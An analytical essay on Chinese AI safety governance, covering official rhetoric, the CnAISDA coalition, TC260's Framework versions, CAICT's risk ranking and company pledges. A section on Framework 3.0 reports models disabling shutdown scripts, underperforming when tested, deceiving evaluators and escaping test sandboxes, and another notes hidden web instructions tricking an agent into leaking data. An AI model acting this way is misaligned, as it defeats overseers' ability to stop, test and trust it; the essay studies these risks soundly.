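For years, Party leaders said that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks that in context they meant national security and China's sovereign control of the technology. The norms that Xue's committee wrote in 2021 included a different call, to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but they were non-binding and came from one ministry. Then, in October 2023, Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative. This short statement of China's principles for international rules contained nearly the same words about human control.

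This is the clearest sign in Sheehan's account of expert language reaching China's leadership, because the wording appears first in a text by an expert committee and later in one that Xi introduced. It suggests awareness, but the phrase committed nobody to anything. "Control" is also ambiguous in Chinese policy. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 Shanghai conference, observes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

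A few weeks after Xi launched the initiative, a Chinese vice-minister and former AI researcher, Wu Zhaohui, attended the Bletchley summit, and China signed its declaration. Sheehan gave the signature little weight because China had other reasons to sign, and he left open whether it reflected "genuine concern or simply geopolitical maneuvering". His caution proved justified when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to talk about AI safety, but the Chinese side consisted more of foreign-policy officials with other priorities, and the talks stalled. Singer and Sheehan later wrote that progress on safety in this period had been slow and largely limited to China's scientific experts.

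The Third Plenum's call for AI safety oversight, in July 2024, is harder to interpret. Sheehan translates the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The plenum decision doesn't specify the kind of safety, so he looked at the surrounding text. The clause appears in the national security part of the decision, in a subsection on public security that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosafety. It directly follows a call for stronger cybersecurity. AI-generated content comes up in a separate section.

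Sheehan concluded from this that the clause probably concerned large-scale threats to the public, similar to industrial disasters or epidemics. He was confident that it did not concern censorship.

The conclusion about censorship is convincing, because leaders concerned about chatbots' political answers would probably have dealt with them alongside other online content. The other conclusion leaves open which large-scale threats to the public the leaders had in mind, since these could include both an AI system that escapes human control and faulty software in a chemical plant. Sheehan himself told Colville that some of the Party's explanatory documents used terms that it had previously used for large industrial accidents. Leaders worried only about such accidents could have written the same clause in the same place.

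The follow-up documents don't settle the matter. An official explainer mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", none of which Western researchers would call a frontier risk. The People's Daily article that called for "frontier safety technology" came much closer. But Singer and colleagues identify its writer as a senior official in Jiangsu Province, so it is a less authoritative guide to the leadership's intentions than the explainer. Sheehan rightly called the overall evidence "mixed".

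He also said it would be clearer if the government wrote specialist laboratories' evaluations into its regulations, so that developers had to test for certain dangers. It would also be clearer if the government created something like the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Seven months after the plenum, China launched CnAISDA.

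### CnAISDA

Singer, Elmgren and Guest based their study of CnAISDA on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents. They describe CnAISDA as the work of a small group of well-connected people who had wanted a Chinese institute since the British and American ones appeared in late 2023. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea. Over the following months, rival groups seemed to compete for the role. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared claiming to represent China's institute. In September, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed a slide at the United Nations that named a Chinese AI safety network. Nothing official followed until CnAISDA launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

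Its public champion is Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who now leads a security research centre at Tsinghua. Yao, Xue and Zeng also played notable roles in building it. Its address and phone number are at Tsinghua, and its members include Peking University, Shanghai AI Lab, Huang's academy and CAICT. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research body under the industry ministry with little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support or represent development interests.

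By making CnAISDA a coalition, the government avoided choosing between competing institutions or creating an agency with powers of its own. CnAISDA represents China abroad and can advise the government. Some of its members test models, but it doesn't do so itself. In October 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an essay by the same three researchers in AI Frontiers. The British institute, by comparison, had an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

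This fits the sceptical objection rather well. Singer and colleagues believe the experts involved are sincerely worried about catastrophe, but they think the government backed them mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions. Sheehan had identified the same motive behind China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration. Experts got what they asked for when it served a purpose the government already had. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, has publicly confirmed that CnAISDA has government support, but this doesn't show that the leadership shares its founders' fears.

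Singer and colleagues did see a hint that CnAISDA was influencing the leadership. The official summary of the April 2025 Politburo session called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Two months earlier, CnAISDA had circulated a document in Paris that proposed "early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks". The resemblance is suggestive, but the Party didn't need to get this vocabulary from CnAISDA. The Third Plenum decision, written before CnAISDA existed, had already called for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" in biosafety. Officials would have used the same words for AI if they regarded it as another public hazard.

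The three researchers proposed an early test of CnAISDA's influence: whether top leaders would engage seriously with frontier safety at the July 2025 Shanghai conference, and whether concrete commitments would follow. The results were modest. CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety. Chinese companies renewed their voluntary safety commitments under its umbrella, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek, which had signed the original version, was not among them. Premier Li Qiang announced support in his speech for a new World AI Cooperation Organization, which had more to do with spreading AI than with containing it. In AI Frontiers that autumn, the researchers concluded that frontier safety remained secondary to growth and that CnAISDA was "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". They said that a larger domestic role for CnAISDA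 would be stronger evidence that leaders were focused on frontier risk. They thought the best test would be whether it could help move the Chinese system from talking about these risks to reducing them.

By late 2026 it had not clearly passed. Geopolitechs had predicted that the new cooperation organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Twenty-nine countries founded the organisation on 16 July 2026, and Xi presented it as a milestone in his speech at the Shanghai conference. CnAISDA survived, but with much less fanfare. On 18 July it ran a closed-door evening workshop for more than 70 people, including foreign delegates and embassy officials, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Yao opened the workshop by warning about misuse,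 loss of control over long-running tasks, and "cognitive erosion".

CnAISDA has also not brought China into the main international network of AI safety institutes. China was absent from the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* The network has since changed its name, and UK AISI's (2026) list of its ten members still doesn't include China. This is poor evidence about Chinese attitudes, though, because the American government convened the network and may not have wanted China in it.

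Some foreign observers think CnAISDA is a poor guide to China's work on AI safety. The essays in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection for the Asia Society, differ on how far that work has come. Paul Triolo argues that Beijing is building a network of specialised bodies instead of a single institute, as it has done in semiconductors and biotechnology. Shanghai AI Lab builds many of the tools for testing models, while groups in Beijing work on defining the risks and the international standards.

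Triolo's account of the laboratory also shows the network's limits, since there is little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to models from Alibaba or DeepSeek before their release, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. The laboratory also trains its own models, so it would be judging competitors.

Experts may be gaining more influence through technical standards. Zhou Bowen became chair of a new standards group in 2026, with Wei Kai of CAICT as a vice-chair, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Both are among CnAISDA's leaders. Concordia AI also reports that the standards committee TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety. Appointments like these are more informative than conference speeches, because Chinese regulators have used technical standards before to decide what developers must check. The evidence would be much stronger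 if the experts used their positions to write tests for loss of control or biological misuse and the CAC then made those tests compulsory.

### The cycle of control and growth

In their July 2025 paper, Singer and Sheehan offer a broader theory of Chinese AI policy, in which experts are less central. They argue that leaders loosen control and use technology to promote growth when they feel technologically behind, then tighten control again when they feel secure. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

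| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go Era, 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Steady growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, little regulation |
| Crackdown Era, 2020 to late 2022 | Level with or ahead of the United States in key areas | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Fines for technology companies; rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
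| Catch-Up Era, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI |
| Crossroads Era, from early 2025 | Confident again, after DeepSeek | Weak | Unsettled, with some signs of tightening |

The CAC issued its deepfake rules in 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared. Within months, China's leaders were facing a weak economy, protests against pandemic lockdowns, new American chip controls and a technology in which their companies had fallen behind. The CAC softened its generative AI rules, and the National Development and Reform Commission was listed second among the seven bodies that signed the final version. The order of signatures is a guide to rank in the Chinese bureaucracy, so this was a sign that the economic planners had gained influence.

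Zhang Linghan, a leading scholar of Chinese AI law, titled an analysis of the rules with a saying common in Party circles: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Sheehan had heard scholars and policy advisers use it too. By that logic, slow development is itself a security problem, so anyone in Beijing who proposes slowing down for safety starts at a disadvantage. The saying's use among scholars and advisers also shows that experts don't all push for caution. Sheehan expected safety work to increase alongside the effort to catch up, but he did not suggest that safety would take precedence.

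The theory is useful, but it rests on only three completed periods, and economic growth, one of its two causes, fits policy in only two of them. Technological confidence fits in all three. Singer and Sheehan write that confidence and growth had moved together until 2025, but by their own figures growth was healthy between 2017 and 2020, when leaders felt behind in technology and regulation was light. The loosening after 2022 was also only partial. Entrepreneurs whom Sheehan met in Shanghai in 2024 told him that the CAC still enforced its rules intensively, and he concluded that it was constantly testing models and revising its idea of unacceptable content.

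If confidence is the better guide to Chinese policy, China should have tightened control after DeepSeek's success, and to some extent it has. In 2025 regulators adopted compulsory labels for AI-generated content, provincial officials reportedly screened DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of its employees reportedly surrendered their passports. By the end of October 2026, Concordia AI was explaining new Chinese export controls on AI. But most of these measures concern information, secrecy or keeping technology in China. The Crackdown Era produced strict rules but did almost nothing about frontier risk, so a new period of tightening would not necessarily address it.

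The theory also offers a rival explanation for the change in Xi's language. On 8 July 2026 he told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", which Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) called an escalation. At the Shanghai conference later that month he said that "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as translated in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Arcesati believes this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control of AI in particular.

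Going by Carnegie's 2024 argument, the scientists may have finally persuaded officials. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, has a different explanation. Lu writes that when Chinese models lagged, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that the models are close to the frontier, leaders have more reason to deal with it and to reassure foreign customers.

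These explanations are compatible. Growing confidence can explain why Xi raised the subject in 2026 and not in 2023, but not why he used the term "loss of control." A confident leader who wanted only to tighten control could have used the Party's older vocabulary of stability and security. Chinese scientists had been using "loss of control" for years and are the most likely source of the term.

It is less clear whether the officials who write and enforce the rules had also changed their thinking. Alvin Wang Graylin, who also attended the conference, reports in the Graylin and colleagues collection that contacts close to the regulators still defined "safety" in practice as security and control of information. Loss of control was largely absent from the priorities of Chinese AI companies, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. In September, however, Concordia AI reported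 that China's AI regulator had itself flagged the risks of loss of control and AI-assisted biological harm.

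## What Chinese rules and standards put first

Chinese officials and their advisers publish long lists of AI risks, but these lists don't show which risks the government would act on first. A regulator can flag a risk, as the CAC did in September 2026, without requiring anyone to address it. The rules that developers must obey are a better guide, though an imperfect one. A government may worry a great deal about a danger without knowing what to require, or may regulate a small one because the rule is easy to write.

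### What developers have to do

A company that wants to launch a model legally in China must first file it with the CAC. According to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, the standards for these filings, in effect since November 2025, require developers to filter their training data, annotate it by set methods, and question the model to check that its answers are "safe". Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering every language the service supports, and they must update it at least once a month, including after release.

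The list of 31 risks in these standards puts political content first, though some of the others match international lists. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* similarly found that the country's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms and not emerging frontier risks. The CAC could easily change this focus. Ng pointed out in 2024 that regulators could add a question about biological weapons whenever they liked, and a few hundred more test questions would cost a large developer very little.

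Other rules apply to products in use. Companies must label AI-generated content, and a regulation on companion chatbots bans AI partners for minors. Concordia AI reads the companion regulation as encouraging these chatbots in principle while limiting them. Neither rule has much to do with weapons or loss of control.

The rules for AI agents come closer to addressing frontier risk. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC and other agencies told developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by an agent, and at recovering from it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The agencies also said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions, and named "operational loss of control" as a risk, alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. Making an agent easy to stop, even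 if only to protect a customer's files, also helps against more dangerous agents. But the instruction to get better sets no threshold, so a developer could follow it without ever testing whether its model would resist being stopped.

Legislation has added little so far. China amended its Cybersecurity Law to include a clause on AI, but *AI Safety in China #23* found that the clause created no new legal requirements. China still has no general AI law. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led one of the unofficial drafts. Concordia AI reports that he wants the State Council to have explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of AI systems that could threaten human survival, which suggests he thinks current law doesn't clearly give the government this power. He also concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a general AI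 law. In August 2026, a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation, but did not promise a bill.

California's frontier AI law, which drew on the report Singer helped write, is almost the reverse of the Chinese system. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including help with weapons and loss of control, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers don't need the state's approval to release a model. Chinese regulators therefore have much more power over a release than Californian ones, but they use it mainly to control political content and everyday harms.

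### What each version of the Framework added

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework lists risks and countermeasures for them. The framework is voluntary, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee companies, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

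Version 1.0, from September 2024, already described loss of control. According to The Straits Times, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. TC260 also noted that AI could make biological and chemical weapons easier to build. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* called this a "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks".

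Version 2.0 followed a year later. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) count nearly thirty risks in it and consider its discussion of catastrophe much deeper than the first version's. TC260 now warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here "loss of control" means the spread of dangerous knowledge, not an AI system escaping, so a search for the term would turn up two different concerns. The drafters feared that terrorists could get such knowledge from models that look up documents while answering, and their countermeasure was to keep sensitive material about these weapons out of the training data.

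TC260 also made the scenario of an escaping AI more specific, adding that the AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before starting to gather resources and seek power. It recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and said humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. An expert interpretation on the CAC's website later explained that this was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

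The treatment of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, was weaker. TC260 warned that criminals could use them to train malicious models, and that a flaw in one base model could spread to everything built on it. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these risks, but they find the remedy "unsatisfying" because TC260 only called for better assessment of how flaws spread.

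The biggest change in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is that it describes much model misbehaviour as something that has already happened. It lists acquiring permissions and resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions among the inherent flaws of models. A box cites industry reports that some models disabled or rewrote their shutdown scripts, some deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, and some broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. The Straits Times reports that two such breakouts had happened recently. Escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face in July, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed a British testing sandbox in August.

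These examples undermine one of the remedies in version 2.0, one-click control, which is of limited use against a model that can disable it. TC260 partly acknowledges this, writing that such behaviour poses new challenges to people's ability to interrupt AI systems and trust safety tests. In the preface, it also says that AI has begun to improve itself in a self-accelerating way, and that people should be alert to whether the speed and direction of progress will escape human control. It calls for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

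TC260 lists many other risks in the same document, including "individual countries" using export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software. Its list of *anquan* risks therefore includes both American chip policy and models that refuse to shut down.

### Which risks have become rules

Because the Framework doesn't rank its risks, the clearest sign of priority is which ones regulators have since turned into standards or rules.

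| Risk | Place in the Framework | Rule or standard by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content that people take for real | Covered by the standards plan for version 1.0 | Compulsory labels |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Discussed in 2.0 | Binding regulation on companion chatbots |
| Agents that exceed their instructions | A category of its own in 3.0 | CAC guidelines; standards in preparation |
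| Help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | In 1.0, expanded in 2.0 | Part of a state think tank's benchmark; no binding test reported |
| Loss of control over advanced AI | In all three versions | Part of the same benchmark; no binding test reported |

Guidance can become standards quickly. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry out version 1.0 four months after it appeared, and some of the labelling standards took effect within another nine months. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, its purpose and the scale of its use. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would.

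So far, China's rules and standards have advanced faster on content and consumer protection than on frontier risk. This may be partly because frontier risks are harder to test for. It is easy to check whether a video carries a label, but nobody has a dependable test for whether a model would escape human control. This explanation is much less convincing for biological weapons, because developers could at least use their existing question banks to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

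In March 2026 TC260 created the AI safety working group that Zhou Bowen chairs. Concordia AI took this as a sign that safety was becoming a higher priority within TC260. At the group's first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The group's four vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency team, a police ministry research institute, a state centre that evaluates information security, and CAICT, so experts on conventional cybersecurity are well represented. TC260's priorities for 2026, published in April, were risk grading, the maturity of companies' security, companion services, agents, model safeguards, and data protection. Weapons and loss of control aren't named, although standards for agents or safeguards could cover both. Concordia suggested watching for a new version of the standards plan to see whether the frontier risks in the Framework would get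 their own standards.

Chinese officials say testing is inadequate. Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at a technical centre under the CAC, said regular professional tests were urgently needed for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Another official said that under the intended system, companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results and regulators would carry out spot checks. Such a system could test for frontier risks, but apart from safeguards, Wang's examples were standard cybersecurity problems.

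### Who the Framework is for

Sheehan and Singer ask whether version 2.0 was written for foreigners or for Chinese officials and companies. If it was for foreigners, it is mainly diplomacy, but if it was for a domestic audience, it is more likely to show what Chinese policymakers think and what they will regulate.

There is some evidence that TC260 also had a foreign audience in mind. It wrote that it created version 1.0 to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and it published both versions in English as well as Chinese. State media also promoted version 2.0 abroad. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) presented version 2.0 to English readers as a guide for international cooperation, and an expert quoted by China Daily (2025) said it brought China closer to international norms.

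Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the main audience was domestic. The first version had led to Chinese standards, which would have been unnecessary if the text were purely diplomatic. TC260 also launched version 2.0 at the CAC's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week. At the UN, China presented a vague initiative to help other countries spread AI through their economies.

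Their argument about the venue is good and also applies to version 3.0. TC260 released that version at the same annual event, in Jinan, shortly before Xi met Trump in Washington. The two earlier versions also came out in September, so the date is weak evidence that the release was preparation for the summit.

The argument about standards is less convincing for catastrophic risk. The Framework has so far led mostly to rules on labelling, which shows only that officials act on the parts about content. The passages on weapons and AI escaping control could still be meant for foreign readers. Version 3.0 is evidence against this, because it includes details, such as altered shutdown scripts, that would be useful to engineers but that diplomats would not need.

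An agency writing for domestic readers can also have motives other than worry about the risk. Geopolitechs argues that the CAC uses the yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy while other bodies represent China abroad. An agency protecting its influence would want a long list of risks, including some it did not expect to deal with soon.

Sheehan and Singer don't think China puts safety first, even when it addresses a domestic audience. They write that China "currently weighs development opportunities more heavily than risk in both rhetoric and practice", but add that the growing technical detail may be giving substance to what had been mostly symbolic talk. The wording of version 3.0 supports their view that development outweighs risk. TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority", in the same sentence that makes preventing risk the starting point and the goal. The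 phrase is weak evidence, though, because the Party has called development its first priority for more than two decades, and officials would probably have included it however worried they were.

### Colville's case against convergence

Colville thinks Western researchers have wrongly concluded from shared vocabulary that Chinese and foreign developers have the same concern. Singer had cited a December 2024 safety pledge by 17 Chinese companies as a sign of "surprising consensus" with foreign developers about catastrophic risk. Colville replies that ten of the 17 also contributed to the CAC's standards, which put political security first. He infers that the companies meant much the same thing by "safety" in the pledge and the standards.

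He also tested the result by asking three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and instead praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model named some but also recommended government initiatives.

Colville is right that Chinese regulators put control of politically sensitive content first, and the people he criticises agree. Sheehan and Singer call it "the core driver of China's binding AI regulations to date" and don't expect that to change. Concordia AI reports that CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, found that foreign safety tests tend to stress frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

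His inference about the pledge is weaker. Any large Chinese developer has a commercial reason to help write the standards its products must pass, so the overlap is likely whether or not its researchers also worry about catastrophe. The chatbots' answers show that the content rules work, but they don't show how the models would handle dangerous requests.

The Framework's passages on catastrophic risk are also hard to explain as disguised censorship, because a regulator interested only in political content would have no need to discuss models that underperform on purpose.

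Colville also makes an argument that doesn't depend on how one translates *anquan*. Some people who study catastrophic AI risk count it as a catastrophe if an authoritarian government uses AI to manipulate what its citizens know and believe. On that view, a Chinese regulator who enforced the current rules perfectly would make one catastrophic risk worse. Carnegie and Concordia write mostly about weapons and loss of control, so they can report progress on those risks while Colville sees the overall danger growing. They disagree about which outcomes count as catastrophes, and further study of Chinese documents won't resolve that.

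### Control, speed and the security minister

Channing Lee of SCSP argues that the real debate in Beijing is between control and speed, and that the people who worry about frontier risk have little power in it. The government's response to OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026, fits this view quite well. Concordia AI describes how each agency identified a different kind of problem. The industry ministry's vulnerability database flagged insecure versions of the software. The national computer emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that the agent could spread misinformation. The head of the National Data Administration, part of the planning commission, said that a good agent should be honest about risks and reliable at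 solving problems. These were all reasonable concerns, and none depended on the possibility of losing control of advanced AI.

Lee relies mainly on an essay by Chen Yixin, the state security minister, published the day before version 3.0 of the Framework. Chen put political security first, but The Straits Times reports that he also warned that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. Using a frontier model to attack power or communications networks would clearly be misuse, so Chen seems to take at least one frontier risk seriously, though as something foreigners might do to China. He called for stronger AI security across the board, but he could want better defences, and perhaps faster Chinese development, without wanting any limit on what Chinese companies build.

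The CAC complicates Lee's account. Lee places it in the control camp, yet it has guided all three versions of the Framework, which contain some of the most explicit official Chinese writing on AI escaping human control. One explanation is that the CAC let outside experts write those passages and doesn't care much about them. Sheehan and Singer suggest another, observing that an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. If officials see it that way, their preoccupation with control gives them their own reason to worry about the scenario that worries foreign safety researchers.

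This would blur Lee's division between control and frontier risk but wouldn't affect the point about power. Officials who fear loss of control mainly as a threat to the Party would probably deal first with the threats they see every day, and the binding rules so far are consistent with that.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* suggested, in discussing a 2025 security essay, that the slogan "safe, reliable and controllable" indicated concern about loss of control of AI. Sheehan had interpreted nearly the same slogan as a reference to national security and sovereign control of technology. His interpretation is safer, because officials had been using the slogan for years before they wrote about AI escaping human control. Concordia's case is much stronger when it relies on documents like the Framework, which explicitly describe loss of control.

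### A medium-to-low priority

CAICT's November 2025 report is the most direct evidence of priorities because it ranks the risks. It also reflects more than one think tank's opinion, since the report's four authors are affiliated with CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, according to Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI for the newsletter ChinAI. Ding also found them well informed about foreign research.

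The authors rank risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to Concordia AI's summary, severe and likely risks already present in current systems get high priority, though the authors give no examples. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. Loss of control of artificial general intelligence ranks lower because, although extremely severe, it is unlikely in the near term. The authors recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it.

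CAICT's ranking depends heavily on how it weighs the three factors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a data leak would do one unit of harm and has a 90% chance of happening, while loss of control would do 10,000 units and has a one in 1,000 chance. The expected harm is 0.9 units from the leak and ten from loss of control, so an official who multiplied severity by likelihood would put loss of control first. Someone can therefore accept CAICT's description of the risks and reject its ranking. Many Western researchers who worry about catastrophic risk reason this way. CAICT's approach is closer to that of an ordinary safety regulator, who deals first with accidents that are already happening.

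CAICT was much more active on cyberattacks. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated two of them high risk and nine medium. Testers without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and the models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to trick them. CAICT, a state think tank, published these results even though they reflect poorly on three leading Chinese developers. Concordia AI found no discussion of biological, chemical or nuclear misuse in the report, which surprised it because CAICT's president had stressed those dangers in public.

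For Lee and Colville, this report shows that experts close to the ministries rank loss of control below ordinary data leaks. Concordia acknowledges the low ranking but points to the call for monitoring. The sceptics' reading better describes priorities in late 2025. A government can prepare for a risk in the long term while doing very little about it now, and CAICT's own published tests had become narrower. In April 2024 they covered whether models sought power or showed hostility to humanity, but the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucinations, as ChinAI points out.

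CAICT's ranking of loss of control below data leaks may not last, because it rests on a judgement about the near term. CAICT treated loss of control as a distant problem of artificial general intelligence. Ten months later, TC260 described existing models that had resisted shutdown and broken into outside systems. By CAICT's own criteria, such incidents should raise both the assessed likelihood of the risk and the assessed maturity of the technology. If a later edition kept the same ranking, that would suggest CAICT had other reasons for it.

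There were signs in 2026 that China was paying more attention to AI safety. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May that safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that officials "haven't made up their mind on what they think of it". In February, CAICT added a frontier category to its benchmark, with tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would run the rest and publish the results.

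## What Chinese companies do about frontier risk

By late 2026 Chinese regulators had announced no binding test for biological misuse or loss of control, so companies largely decide for themselves what to do about these dangers, and their conduct is useful evidence of how seriously they take them. Safety tests take staff and computing time, and a delayed release can lose customers to a competitor, so a company that doesn't care about frontier risk has little reason to test or delay. But even such a company has good reason to sign a pledge, which takes almost no effort and pleases officials and foreign customers. In October 2025, Singer and his colleagues wrote in AI Frontiers that a key indicator of concern about safety in China would be whether developers complied with their commitments.

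Some company practices are better evidence than others of how seriously a company takes frontier risk. If a company publishes a risk threshold, meaning a test result that would make it hold back a model, outsiders can later check whether it kept to that threshold. Testing before release matters most when a bad result could change the release. A staged release, in which a company first offers a model in a limited form, such as only on its own servers, gives the company time to find problems. Spending on safety staff is harder to interpret in China. SCSP argues that a Chinese developer's most immediate worry is usually breaking the rules on political content, not a future capability threshold, so a large safety team may spend most of its time on censorship.

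### The promises made in Seoul and Beijing

Chinese companies have joined two main sets of voluntary commitments. The first came out of the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. China's AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with the state think tank CAICT, organised the second that December.

| | Seoul commitments | AI Industry Alliance pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese signatories | Zhipu at first; three companies by early 2025 | 17, including Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei |
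| Thresholds | Define when a severe risk becomes intolerable | Identify and reduce risks throughout development |
| Testing | Assess severe risks before deployment | Red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave |
| Staff and research | Invest in safety research | Dedicated safety teams; research on frontier safety, especially for agents and robots |
| Disclosure | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | More transparency and outside oversight |

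In January 2025 Singer argued in a Carnegie commentary that Chinese companies' promises were converging with Western ones. The overlap in the table supports him, and so does CAICT's follow-up. According to *AI Safety in China #19*, CAICT asked the signatories for details of their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both documents mainly concern dangerous capabilities, so CAICT apparently had more than political content in mind. Colville's objection that the companies meant censorship by "safety" therefore applies less to CAICT than to the companies.

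The biggest difference between the two sets of promises is that the Seoul commitments put much more emphasis on thresholds. Without a threshold, a company can keep its promise to test a model and then release it whatever the result.

### Whether companies kept their promises

According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025, and compliance elsewhere was patchy. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks, more than double the number at the start of the year. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 developers with published policies, none of them from mainland China.

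Most of the twelve are American, but the list also includes Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada, so publishing a framework was not only an American practice. Chinese companies may have stayed silent because they did not want to announce their own limits before the regulator had chosen one, although Zhipu had signed in Seoul.

The domestic pledge is harder to check because signatories reported to CAICT, which wanted to compile best practices for the industry. Concordia and SemiAnalysis both found that the public record on transparency is poor, but some companies probably test more than they disclose. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly runs internal evaluations for frontier risks without disclosing the results, according to SCSP. Private tests can make a product safer, but they don't help outsiders judge how careful a company is.

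International rankings also depend on what companies disclose. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk. The reviewers relied largely on public information and a survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey, but neither did xAI or France's Mistral. A company that tests in secret and ignores the survey will get much the same grade as one that doesn't test. The reviewers also found that the whole industry was weakest on plans to keep very capable AI under control, so a low mark there doesn't by itself set a Chinese company apart.

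In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the reviewers noted that Zhipu had shared more about its risk assessment, but that its disclosures still fell short.

### Shanghai AI Lab's red lines

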